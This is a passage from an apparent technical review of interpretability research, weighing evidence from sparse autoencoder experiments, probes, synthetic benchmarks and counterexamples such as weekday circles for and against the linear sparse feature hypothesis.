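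In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched latents to tags by comparing how often a latent fired in a post with whether the post had the tag, and kept the 50 best matches that passed a few filters, including one for output score. On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting.

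Prompting improved as well, so the new topics were probably easier than the old descriptions. But the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for whether the concept was present, which easier topics alone would not explain. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore attribute most of the problem to the labels, whereas Arad and colleagues attribute it to latents that have little effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice for steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe steer about equally well, which could mean that feature splitting has spread one concept over several latents.

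Both replies had good independent reasons for changing the selection. Wu and colleagues had blamed the descriptions before anyone replied, and earlier studies had found that a latent's activations and its effects can differ. Arad and colleagues also tested the output score outside the benchmark, by counting related words in generated text, and found that it picked out latents that steered better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings by hand for good steering on one layer and seven forums, which could have produced an artificial success, but they held out another layer and four forums.

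The two replies show that some of an SAE's latents control the output and that *AxBench* underestimated them. Neither shows that an SAE has a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. The output score is itself a small steering test, so latents that pass it unsurprisingly steer better, and Jørgensen and Hansen started with many tags and kept the best matches. The replies therefore defend the SAEs' usefulness for steering but support the hypothesis only indirectly.

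The three negative results are also less independent than they seem. All three studies used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B or its chat version, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model and *AxBench* covered three other sites. If those SAEs had a common defect, such as too low an L0, it could have contributed to all three failures. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, repeated failures that share auxiliaries barely lower the probability of the hypothesis.

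### Latents for reasoning

Apparent successes also depend on the evaluation. Several researchers have identified "reasoning features" by looking for latents more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to refute such claims. To count as a reasoning feature, a latent had to fire on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical phrases such as "therefore", and keep firing on paraphrases that preserve the reasoning's logic.

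In one study, researchers selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the latent and rewordings of real reasoning that did not. No latent met all the study's criteria. In a small additional experiment, steering with such latents hardly changed the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks.

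Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the L1 penalty. Suppose reasoning text produces a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction, and a varying pattern spread over many perpendicular directions. With λ = 0.5, shrinkage reduces a cue of strength 1 to 0.75. A pattern of the same total strength keeps about 42% of its squared length if it is spread over four directions, but only about 0.2% if it is spread over 100, because each part is then usually below λ/2 and is set to zero. Even an SAE with a perfect dictionary therefore loses almost all of a widely spread pattern while keeping most of the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

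In this model the varying pattern is linear but not sparse, since it uses all its directions at once. If reasoning has this form, the sparsity claim is false for reasoning, and the SAE's tendency to learn cues is a consequence. But the experiments do not establish that reasoning has this form, because the results would be the same if the network had no general representation of reasoning, only separate features for words and steps that occur in it. That would be compatible with the hypothesis, which does not require every concept that researchers can name to be a feature.

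The injection test is also rather strict. A network might have a feature for "reasoning is under way here" and activate it at the word "therefore", because that word usually accompanies reasoning. Such a feature would fail the second criterion even though the network used it. Ma and colleagues set out to test whether these latents deserve the label "reasoning", and their results justify rejecting that label more clearly than they justify conclusions about the network. The results may also help explain the failures on new data, because Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents for their probes in much the same way, by how differently they responded to two sets of texts. Latents chosen like this can respond to cues that disappear when the data change.

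### Why the probe's success supports linearity

When a linear probe beats an SAE, the result can be evidence against the SAE and for part of the hypothesis. The probe can succeed only if some fixed direction separates activations with the concept from those without it. Such a direction may not exist. In the Othello network, a nonlinear probe could distinguish black discs from white ones, but no linear probe could. A successful linear probe therefore supports linearity for its concept at that layer.

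The evidence has to come from new examples, because a linear classifier in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B can almost always fit even random labels on 4,046 training examples. The AUC of 0.999 on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks is therefore much more informative than the perfect training score. The *AxBench* probes are weaker evidence of abstract concepts, because a classifier using only word counts had an AUC of 0.914, close to the probes' 0.940.

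Even a convincing probe tests only part of the hypothesis. It finds one direction but does not show how many features are active or how many the network has, so it does not test sparsity or superposition. It also does not show that the network uses the direction, because that requires an intervention. ReFT-r1 provides some evidence of this kind, since adding a single direction steered Gemma 2 fairly well. But it was trained to find a direction that changes the output, and the network may not normally use that direction.

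The pattern of successes and failures can still narrow down the explanation:

| Situation | Linear probe | Best single latent | Probe on many latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is a feature and the SAE learned it | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| The concept is a feature but the SAE did not learn it | succeeds | usually fails | may succeed if other latents contain the information |
| The concept combines many features that the SAE learned | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
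| The concept is not linear at this layer | fails | usually fails | may succeed, because the encoder is nonlinear |

Only the second row is a failure to recover a feature. In the third row, the SAE has done what the hypothesis predicts, but it performs poorly because the experimenter wanted a single latent. In the usual comparison, a probe does well and a single latent does poorly, which is consistent with both rows. A probe on many latents does not always distinguish the two cases either, because information about a missing feature may be spread across other latents.

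To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know whether the concept is one of the network's features. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating the probing experiments on small models with known features, such as those trained on board games. If a probe on the true features also performed worse than an ordinary probe there, the usefulness assumption would be false for that task.

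## Testing the method on data with known features

Kantamneni and colleagues suggested repeating SAE experiments on small models whose features are known. A simpler method is to generate activations without a model, using the equation of the hypothesis and choosing the features' directions, strengths and frequencies. Linearity, sparsity and superposition then hold by construction, so if an SAE misses the features, one of the auxiliary assumptions must be false. The small experiments on hedging, absorption and FISTA used this method. In 2026 two research teams published tests designed to be closer to the conditions in a language model.

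### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a standard set of artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. The most common feature has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. For example, "golden retriever" would occur only with "dog". The features are also weakly correlated in other ways.

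The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, each on 200 million activations. The table gives the results at an L0 of 25, taken from the benchmark's web page, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*. F1 measures how accurately each latent detects the true feature closest to it. For the direction match, they pair each latent with a different true feature and average the pairs' cosine similarities.

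| SAE | F1 | Direction match | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974. SAEs therefore perform worse than probes not only on language models but also on data where every feature is linear and sparse. The size of the gap is less certain because the comparison favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labelled data to choose the best detection threshold for each probe, but counted an SAE latent as active whenever it was above zero.

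The matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. It picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which makes it a stronger encoder than the usual single pass. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more, this SAE explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They infer that the SAE exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

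Knowing the true L0 would not have been enough to choose the sparsity setting either. According to Decode Research, about 25 of the features active on an average input are among the 4,096 most common, which suggests an L0 of 25 for an SAE with 4,096 latents. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both did better at an L0 of 20, with an F1 of 0.82 compared with 0.73 at 25. Decode Research attributes this to absorption, which lets fewer latents fire than there are active features.

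### A dictionary that is too small on purpose

The SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. They regard hedging, which a small dictionary encourages, as part of the problem that a good SAE should solve. Their choice is sensible for a benchmark, but it made the assumption about dictionary size false from the start. The scores alone do not show how much of the failure was due to size and how much to the encoder or training.

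*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a follow-up, helps to separate them. Chanin let an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, propose and test changes to the SAE for a couple of days. At the same size of 4,096, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes. One change was an encoder that corrects its first estimate in a few further steps, much as FISTA does. With more than three steps, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, as the matching pursuit SAE did. Another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 after adding a rule that switches off latents whose removal would hardly hurt the reconstruction.

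The small dictionary therefore did not prevent accurate detection, which surprised Chanin. But it did limit how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, probably because of hedging. The improved SAE had a direction match of 0.84, and when Chanin trained only a decoder and supplied the true strengths, the match was still only about 0.87. The best original SAE was 0.21 short of a perfect match, and about 0.13 of that gap would remain even with a perfect encoder.

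Chanin suspects that some of the improvement comes from tuning the SAE to this one set of data. He had not confirmed the improvement on language models, where one version of the new encoder seemed to break.

### Matched settings and poor recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave their SAEs the correct size, 3,200 latents, and a target L0 of 20. The features occurred independently of each other. They were equally common in one setting, and in the other their frequencies ranged from about 6% down to three in a million, to imitate the many rare features that researchers expect in language models.

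| Frequencies | SAE | Features recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | TopK | 99.9% | not stated |
| Equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | about 0.67 |
| Unequal | TopK | 43% | about 0.71 |
| Unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7% to 9% | about 0.71 |

When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features, yet it explained two-thirds of the variance. This agrees with the diffuse phase in Plascencia's experiments.

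The percentages for unequal frequencies overstate the TopK SAE's failure. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. With this distribution, the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all occurrences, so the TopK SAE missed features that hardly ever appeared. The most common 7% to 9% account for only 50% to 59% of occurrences, so the other three SAEs missed many features that were far from rare.

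Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success of TopK to its strict limit on the number of active latents, which leaves training less room for other solutions. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why BatchTopK did worse. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in sharing the limit across a batch of inputs. It should have suited these data better, because the number of active features varies between inputs, mostly from 11 to 29. It could also have used the dictionary that the TopK SAE found. Either its training never reached that dictionary, or its loss was lower for a wrong one. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by starting a BatchTopK SAE from the TopK directions and checking whether training moves it away from them.

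They also trained the same four types on the SynthSAEBench data, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. All four improved with 100 active latents, about three times the true number of active features. These scores are not comparable with the direction match in the first table, which leaves out features that have no latent.

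### Was recovery possible?

An SAE cannot be blamed for missing features that no method could have found. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, offers a check. The usual method there is L1 minimisation, which considers every list of strengths that would produce the given activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. According to *Compressed Sensing with Prior Information* (2014), it recovers k active features out of N with high probability if the number of dimensions m satisfies

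m ≥ 2k ln(N/k) + 7k/5 + 1

The first term is the largest, and researchers often use it alone as a rule of thumb.

The rule has a geometric explanation. L1 minimisation can fail only if some change to the true strengths leaves the activation the same without increasing the sum. The changes that don't increase the sum form a cone, which is narrow when few features are active. The changes that leave the activation the same form a subspace, which shrinks as the number of dimensions, m, grows. If the feature directions are random, the subspace will almost certainly miss the cone once m exceeds a measure of the cone's width. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) develops this approach for sparse lists and other simple structures.

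| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features (N) | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Average number active (k) | 34 | 20 |
| Dimensions available | 768 | 100 |
| Needed by the rule of thumb | 420 | 203 |
| Needed by the full formula | 469 | 232 |

SynthSAEBench easily satisfies the rule, but the data of Korznikov and colleagues have only half the dimensions it requires. For several reasons, this shortfall does not show that their SAEs had an impossible task.

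203 dimensions are enough, but fewer may do. Estimating the cone's width numerically for 20 active features out of 3,200 gives about 135 dimensions, or about 117 if the method also requires strengths to be non-negative. By the lower estimate, 100 dimensions are enough for inputs with up to 16 active features, which make up about a fifth of the data. The task was therefore hard for L1 minimisation, but less hopeless than if 203 dimensions were needed.

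The logarithm in the rule is also specific to L1 minimisation and similar methods. *The Gelfand widths of ℓₚ-balls for 0 < p ≤ 1* (2010) gives 2k as the minimum number of dimensions any method needs to recover every combination of k features. That minimum is 68 for SynthSAEBench and 40 for the other data, and both have at least that many dimensions. But a method that searched through all combinations of 20 features out of 3,200 would have more than 10⁵¹ to try.

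Most importantly, the rule assumes that the directions are known and only the strengths are missing. An SAE has to find the directions, but it has millions of activations to learn from and may be able to average out its mistakes on single inputs. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions in a space where, according to the rule, L1 minimisation may not recover the strengths. The directions were therefore recoverable when the features had equal frequencies, so the other three SAEs failed because of their own limitations. Nobody has shown how many of the rare features any method could have found when the frequencies were unequal.

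The rule is also about a stronger method than an SAE's encoder, which reads every feature in a single pass. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in k to read back every combination of k features. As a rough guide, 34² is 1,156 and 20² is 400, so both sets of data fall short. That guarantee covers even the most unlucky combinations, however. For a typical input, interference is a sum of many small random overlaps. If all active features have strength 1, its usual size is about

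√(k/m)

The typical interference on an inactive feature is 0.21 times the strength of an active feature in SynthSAEBench and 0.45 times in the data from Korznikov and colleagues. In the latter, an inactive feature looks as strong as an active one when its interference is only about 2.2 times the typical size. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features reach that level on an average input, which is twice the number of features that are truly active. Almost none reach it in SynthSAEBench, which explains why linear probes do so well there.

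Gemma 2 2B may lie between the two datasets. It has 2,304 dimensions, and in *Sparse but Wrong* Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for one of its layers is about 200. If 200 features are active there at once, the typical interference is about 0.29 of a feature's strength. Scores on SynthSAEBench might then overestimate how well a one-pass encoder can work on Gemma 2 2B, and scores on the other data might underestimate it.

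### What a failure on artificial data implies

Some researchers excuse the failures of SAEs on language models by saying that the hypothesis may not hold exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the bottleneck lies in the design and training of SAEs, "not in the representation hypothesis". This is true of their artificial data, which they built to satisfy the hypothesis, but it does not follow for language models. SAEs may be poor tools and a language model's features may also be nonlinear, in which case fixing either problem would leave the other.

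Their results make a failure on a language model less informative. In the earlier worked example, one failed test lowered the probability of the hypothesis from 0.70 to 0.62. Suppose a researcher concludes from the artificial data that SAEs would fail 85% of the time even if the hypothesis were true, instead of 62%. A failure then lowers the probability only to 0.69. A failure could raise the probability above 0.70 only if SAEs failed more often when the hypothesis was true than when it was false. Nothing in these experiments suggests that, since they include no data for which the hypothesis is false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building such data and comparing how SAEs train on them and on language models, which would provide evidence of how often SAEs fail when the hypothesis is false.

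Even the weaker conclusion, that we should expect failure on language models, depends on the artificial data being no harder than real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test for this reason. But they say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the family trees or the amount of overlap, because nobody knows these for a language model. They calculate that directions in SynthSAEBench overlap more than trillions of random directions would in a large modern model. In that respect their data could be harder than real activations, and an SAE that failed on them might still succeed on a language model.

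They also argue that their results carry over to language models because SAEs behave the same way on SynthSAEBench. On both, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction, and probes beat all the SAEs. This is some evidence of similarity, but Chanin says they designed the data to be difficult for SAEs and included known causes of trouble such as family trees. Data built to produce absorption and hedging will show their symptoms even if something else causes the same symptoms in a language model.

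Korznikov and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that more realistic data, with correlated features, could only be harder than theirs. Results from BatchTopK SAEs suggest otherwise. These SAEs found almost none of the equally common, independent features in Korznikov and colleagues' data, but had a direction match of 0.76 on the correlated features of SynthSAEBench. Data without correlations can therefore still be hard, though the two experiments differ in many ways, so they don't show that correlations help.

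It is hard to check which of these results carry over to language models, because the available scores are unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with largely random directions scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma 2 2B, so a high score there can be as uninformative as a low one. They found the same for TopK SAEs and concluded that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not transfer. By their own argument, however, these scores do not measure whether an SAE has recovered the features, so the scores cannot show that TopK loses its advantage.

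Researchers can at least use artificial data to test the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs on language models. He trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, where their true quality is known, and built artificial versions of three of the measures. One of these, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching off latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. When he switched off many latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. Another, targeted probe perturbation, fell during training on Gemma 2 2B when many latents were switched off, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin advises against using either. The most reliable measure was a version of the 113 classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, although even that did not reliably distinguish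 variants of the same type of SAE. He could not use artificial data to test the scores based on written descriptions, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

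## Changing the hypothesis instead of the method

A researcher who blames the dictionary or the encoder for a failed test leaves the linear sparse feature hypothesis unchanged. A researcher can also accept the result and restate the hypothesis to fit it. Researchers have proposed several restatements since 2024, some of which lead to new predictions, while others only make the hypothesis harder to refute.

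### The strong and the weak version

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that "networks represent features as directions" has a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version deserves to be called a hypothesis. In their parody, a defender can answer "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" whenever someone finds a nonlinear feature.

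The weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, can be established by a single example and can't be refuted by counterexamples. The mine/yours directions in the Othello network already establish it for that network, but they give no reason to expect other features, or features in other models, to be linear. An SAE's failure to find a concept isn't evidence against the weak version, which doesn't imply that the SAE would succeed.

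The strong version of the hypothesis is easier to refute, but its defenders can still avoid refutation by changing what counts as a feature. The new labels for the Othello network at least led to an intervention that worked, whereas excluding a feature because it doesn't fit the hypothesis yields no predictions.

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and SAEs, without testing it. Lee and colleagues ask instead for claims about one named feature, and such a claim could turn out to be false.

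### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known counterexample came from SAEs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order. Two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

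They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. To test whether the models used the circle, they moved the activation to another day's position on it and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day.

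Whether the circle contradicts linearity depends on how one describes it. With θ for the angle of a day, its activation is roughly

x = b + cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂

Each weekday's point on the circle is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, although nobody would have listed "the cosine of the weekday" as a feature. Seven directions in the same plane, with one active at a time, describe the days equally well. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace, but they reject the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional.

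In Engels and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, an activation is a sparse sum of low-dimensional features, each with its own small subspace, and the subspaces are almost perpendicular to one another. This version keeps addition, sparsity and superposition but no longer limits each feature to a single direction. To stop researchers from bundling any features they like, Engels and colleagues require that a multi-dimensional feature not split into independent parts, as latitude and longitude do, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog do. They therefore consider their version stricter than the original.

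Under the second condition, seven isolated points for the weekdays would strictly count as reducible, because a line can pass through any two of them, which separates off a one-dimensional part. Engels and colleagues use graded scores instead, and they note that a continuous circle would score better than a few clusters.

The restatement began well by Lakatos's criterion, because it implied that editing the circle would change the answers, and the edits did change them. It has made little further progress so far. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. GPT-2 also has the circle of weekdays but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about what guessing would give, so a model can contain a circle that it cannot use for this task.

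### A ring or seven spokes

The circle and the seven separate directions both represent the days of the week, but they differ in whether the points between days have meaning. If a network represents the week as a continuous quantity, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps midnight. A curve or surface on which every position stands for a value is called a feature manifold. Engels and colleagues found some support for a continuous representation in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

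Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in more detail, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but explicit clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not along the ring.

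Points between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

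They also moved the activation around the ring at a steady speed in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they edited a layer close to the output, which left few later layers to sharpen the differences. This evidence is weaker than the rest. Gupta and colleagues say that the causes of such stable regions are not well understood, and that the model's outputs for the weekday names account for much of the pattern.

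The continuous manifold hypothesis led to a risky prediction, which failed for weekdays. The results look more like seven ordinary features, each of which weakens along its own direction as the evidence for it weakens. Only their arrangement is unusual, because they are evenly spaced in a plane and neighbouring days have a dot product of about 0.62, far from the 0 of perpendicular directions. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays take only seven values, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later tests. That is a reasonable limit on their result, but anyone who now exempts discrete concepts from the manifold view should say beforehand which concepts it does cover.

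The Minkowski representation hypothesis, which Thomas Fel and co-workers proposed for the image model DINOv2 in 2025, departs further from the original. It describes an activation as a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a few fixed points. One average might place an animal between a rabbit and a cat, and another might place its colour between brown and white. This is plausible because each attention head outputs a weighted average and the block adds these outputs together. The proposal keeps addition and a form of sparsity but gives up directions along which a feature can grow without limit, which implies that the region of activations the network uses has boundaries. Steering that breaks down at high strengths would be only weak evidence for such boundaries, since a network may misbehave on any activation far from those that occurred in training.

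### A code that uses magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a clearer exception to linearity in a much simpler network, described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single list of numbers, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Even the smallest network, which had a list of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

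To find out how the networks stored the tokens, the researchers tried to change chosen tokens in memory and checked whether the networks output the altered sequence. The table gives the success rates for three hypotheses about how the networks encoded the tokens.

| Size of memory | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | Position stored as magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
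| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude code stores a token along the same direction wherever it occurs, with a strength that depends on its position. Suppose the strengths for three positions are 1, ½ and ¼. If token A is second, the total along A's direction is ½, ¾, 1½ or 1¾, depending on whether A also occurs elsewhere. If A is not second, the total is 0, ¼, 1 or 1¼. No single threshold separates the two sets, so a linear probe cannot detect whether A was second, although the memory contains that information. Csordás and colleagues compare the code to the layers of an onion.

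This drops the idea that each feature has its own direction but keeps the idea that features add. To change token A into token B at a given position, the researchers added the difference between the two tokens' directions, scaled for that position. The code also doesn't use nearly perpendicular directions for the 270 combinations of token and position.

The failed linear tests also rest on an auxiliary assumption. The method assigned each dimension, after a rotation, to at most one position, so it could find only perpendicular subspaces. Features in superposition could overlap and still be linear. Csordás and colleagues showed that the method worked on a small control network, so size alone can't explain the failure, but overlap still could. The success of the magnitude code is better evidence against linear features. Csordás and colleagues inferred this code after noticing that the small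 networks' gates, which control how much new input enters the memory, closed gradually, and they used it to predict which edits would work.

This makes the magnitude code progressive in Lakatos's sense, but only for small recurrent networks on an artificial task. The largest networks had linear subspaces for each position, as the hypothesis predicts. The small networks are still a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis if it covers all neural networks, but not if it was restricted to language models beforehand.

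### Dark matter

Both of these counterexamples concern features that somebody identified. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the "dark matter" that SAEs leave unexplained. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from its input activation. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors.

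An SAE's error can be linearly predictable because the SAE has no latent for some feature. The reconstruction then lacks that feature's contribution, which a linear map can often predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues think the predictable part of the error contains most of the features not yet learned, and it did shrink as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance regardless of dictionary size, as long as L0 stayed the same.

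Gao and colleagues had already suggested that activations might contain a denser component, such as random noise, which a sparse dictionary would never capture. This would drop the sparsity assumption for part of each activation. Two findings fit this hypothesis. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part of the error reconstructed it poorly, and their latents were less interpretable. Omitting that part also harmed the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size, so it does affect the network's output.

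However, an SAE can produce unpredictable errors even if every feature is linear and sparse. For example, a JumpReLU latent can reconstruct a feature exactly when the feature's strength is above the latent's threshold, but it outputs zero below the threshold. The error is then not a linear function of the feature's strength, even though the feature is linear. So the part of the error that the researchers call "nonlinear error" does not imply that the network has nonlinear features.

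Their attempts to reduce the error gave mixed evidence about its cause. The error fell when L0 was higher, which suggests that the sparsity setting causes some of it. Computing the strengths separately for each activation, instead of using the one-pass encoder, reduced the error only slightly. This makes the encoder less likely to be the cause, though Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that better strengths hardly help when the dictionary is wrong. Using predictions from SAEs on earlier parts of the network reduced the error more.

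Positing a dense component implies that the floor will remain in SAEs larger than any yet trained. But an L0 that is too low could produce the same floor, so training a larger SAE would not distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the unpredictable error on artificial data, where every feature is linear and sparse, would help more. If the error were as large there as in Gemma, the error in Gemma would be no reason to give up sparsity.

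### Interference that helps

The most conservative revision keeps all three claims. In the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, overlap between directions is harmful, and the network has to keep it small or filter it out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this holds for unrelated features but not for features that tend to occur together.

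Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" always appear together, and that a network stores both along one direction, each with a length of 1/√2. When both are present, the reading for "Christmas" is

½ (from "Christmas") + ½ (from "December") = 1

Half of the correct answer comes from interference. The squared lengths sum to only 1, whereas those of two separate directions of length one would sum to 2. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore favors the shared direction. The disadvantage is that "Christmas" reads only ½ when it appears alone.

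Prieto and colleagues trained the small network from the 2022 toy experiments on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. The network's directions for the months formed a circle, because each month appears most often with its neighbours in the calendar. A linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, although none of the directions were perpendicular.

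The circle was already known, so deriving it earns little credit under Lakatos's rule. Other results were less expected. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only input, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing the word. The circle of months also disappeared when the network had enough dimensions to give each month its own perpendicular direction. Word statistics could explain why GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays it cannot calculate with, and why the seven spokes lie in calendar order. But these results come from a deliberately simple network, and Prieto and colleagues have not shown that language models form their circles the same way.

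They also suggest how to tell such a circle from a manifold that a network needs for its calculations. They trained a network to answer which way one US city lies from another, using each pair of cities at most once. The network learned a map, which word statistics could not have produced. Its accuracy was 93% when they kept only the directions for the two map coordinates, and fell to 22% when they removed those directions. Each coordinate was linear, so even this manifold fits the original hypothesis if "position from north to south" counts as a feature.

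If Prieto and colleagues are right about language models, related features have similar directions in these models, which would undermine Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method for estimating the right L0. The revision therefore protects the hypothesis but makes at least one auxiliary assumption less plausible.

### Normal science or moving the target

Defenders can reply that refining a young theory is normal science, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for work that develops a framework instead of overturning it. Engels and colleagues call multi-dimensional features a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues did not offer their toy model as a finished account of real networks. On this view, the first formulation should be expected to change, and the work on correlated features is a good example of what revision can achieve.

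According to Engels and colleagues, an early version of their paper led researchers to separate the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add up. Csordás and colleagues report that Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy model, then argued that representing features as directions was the more significant part. He may well be right, but the order of events gives some reason for caution. If researchers decide which part of a theory matters only after seeing a counterexample, that counterexample cannot test the part they keep.

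In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they were persuaded that features and superposition are "a pragmatically useful theory", but that it "still isn't that tested". They also considered higher-dimensional manifolds in superposition quite plausible. Defending the theory as useful resembles Dethier's view of auxiliaries as tools, which can be reliable without being true. It also makes poor scores in classification or steering harder to dismiss than they are for someone who defends superposition as a true description of networks, who can say that those scores measure only usefulness.

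## What to fix before the test

A failed SAE test counts against the linear sparse feature hypothesis only if the researchers settled beforehand what the hypothesis claims about the network they are studying and whether their SAE would have found the features if that claim were true. In most of the tests described so far, the researchers left at least one of these questions open.

### A claim that can turn out false

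Lee and colleagues propose a definition that settles the first point for a single feature. A researcher fixes a model, a layer, a distribution of inputs and a feature. Specifying the feature means giving the correct label y for each input, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε. With x for the activation, the layer represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average of loss(Wx + b, y) ≤ ε

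over the chosen inputs. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from its use. The network uses the representation if a specified intervention on x changes the output in the way a change in the feature should.

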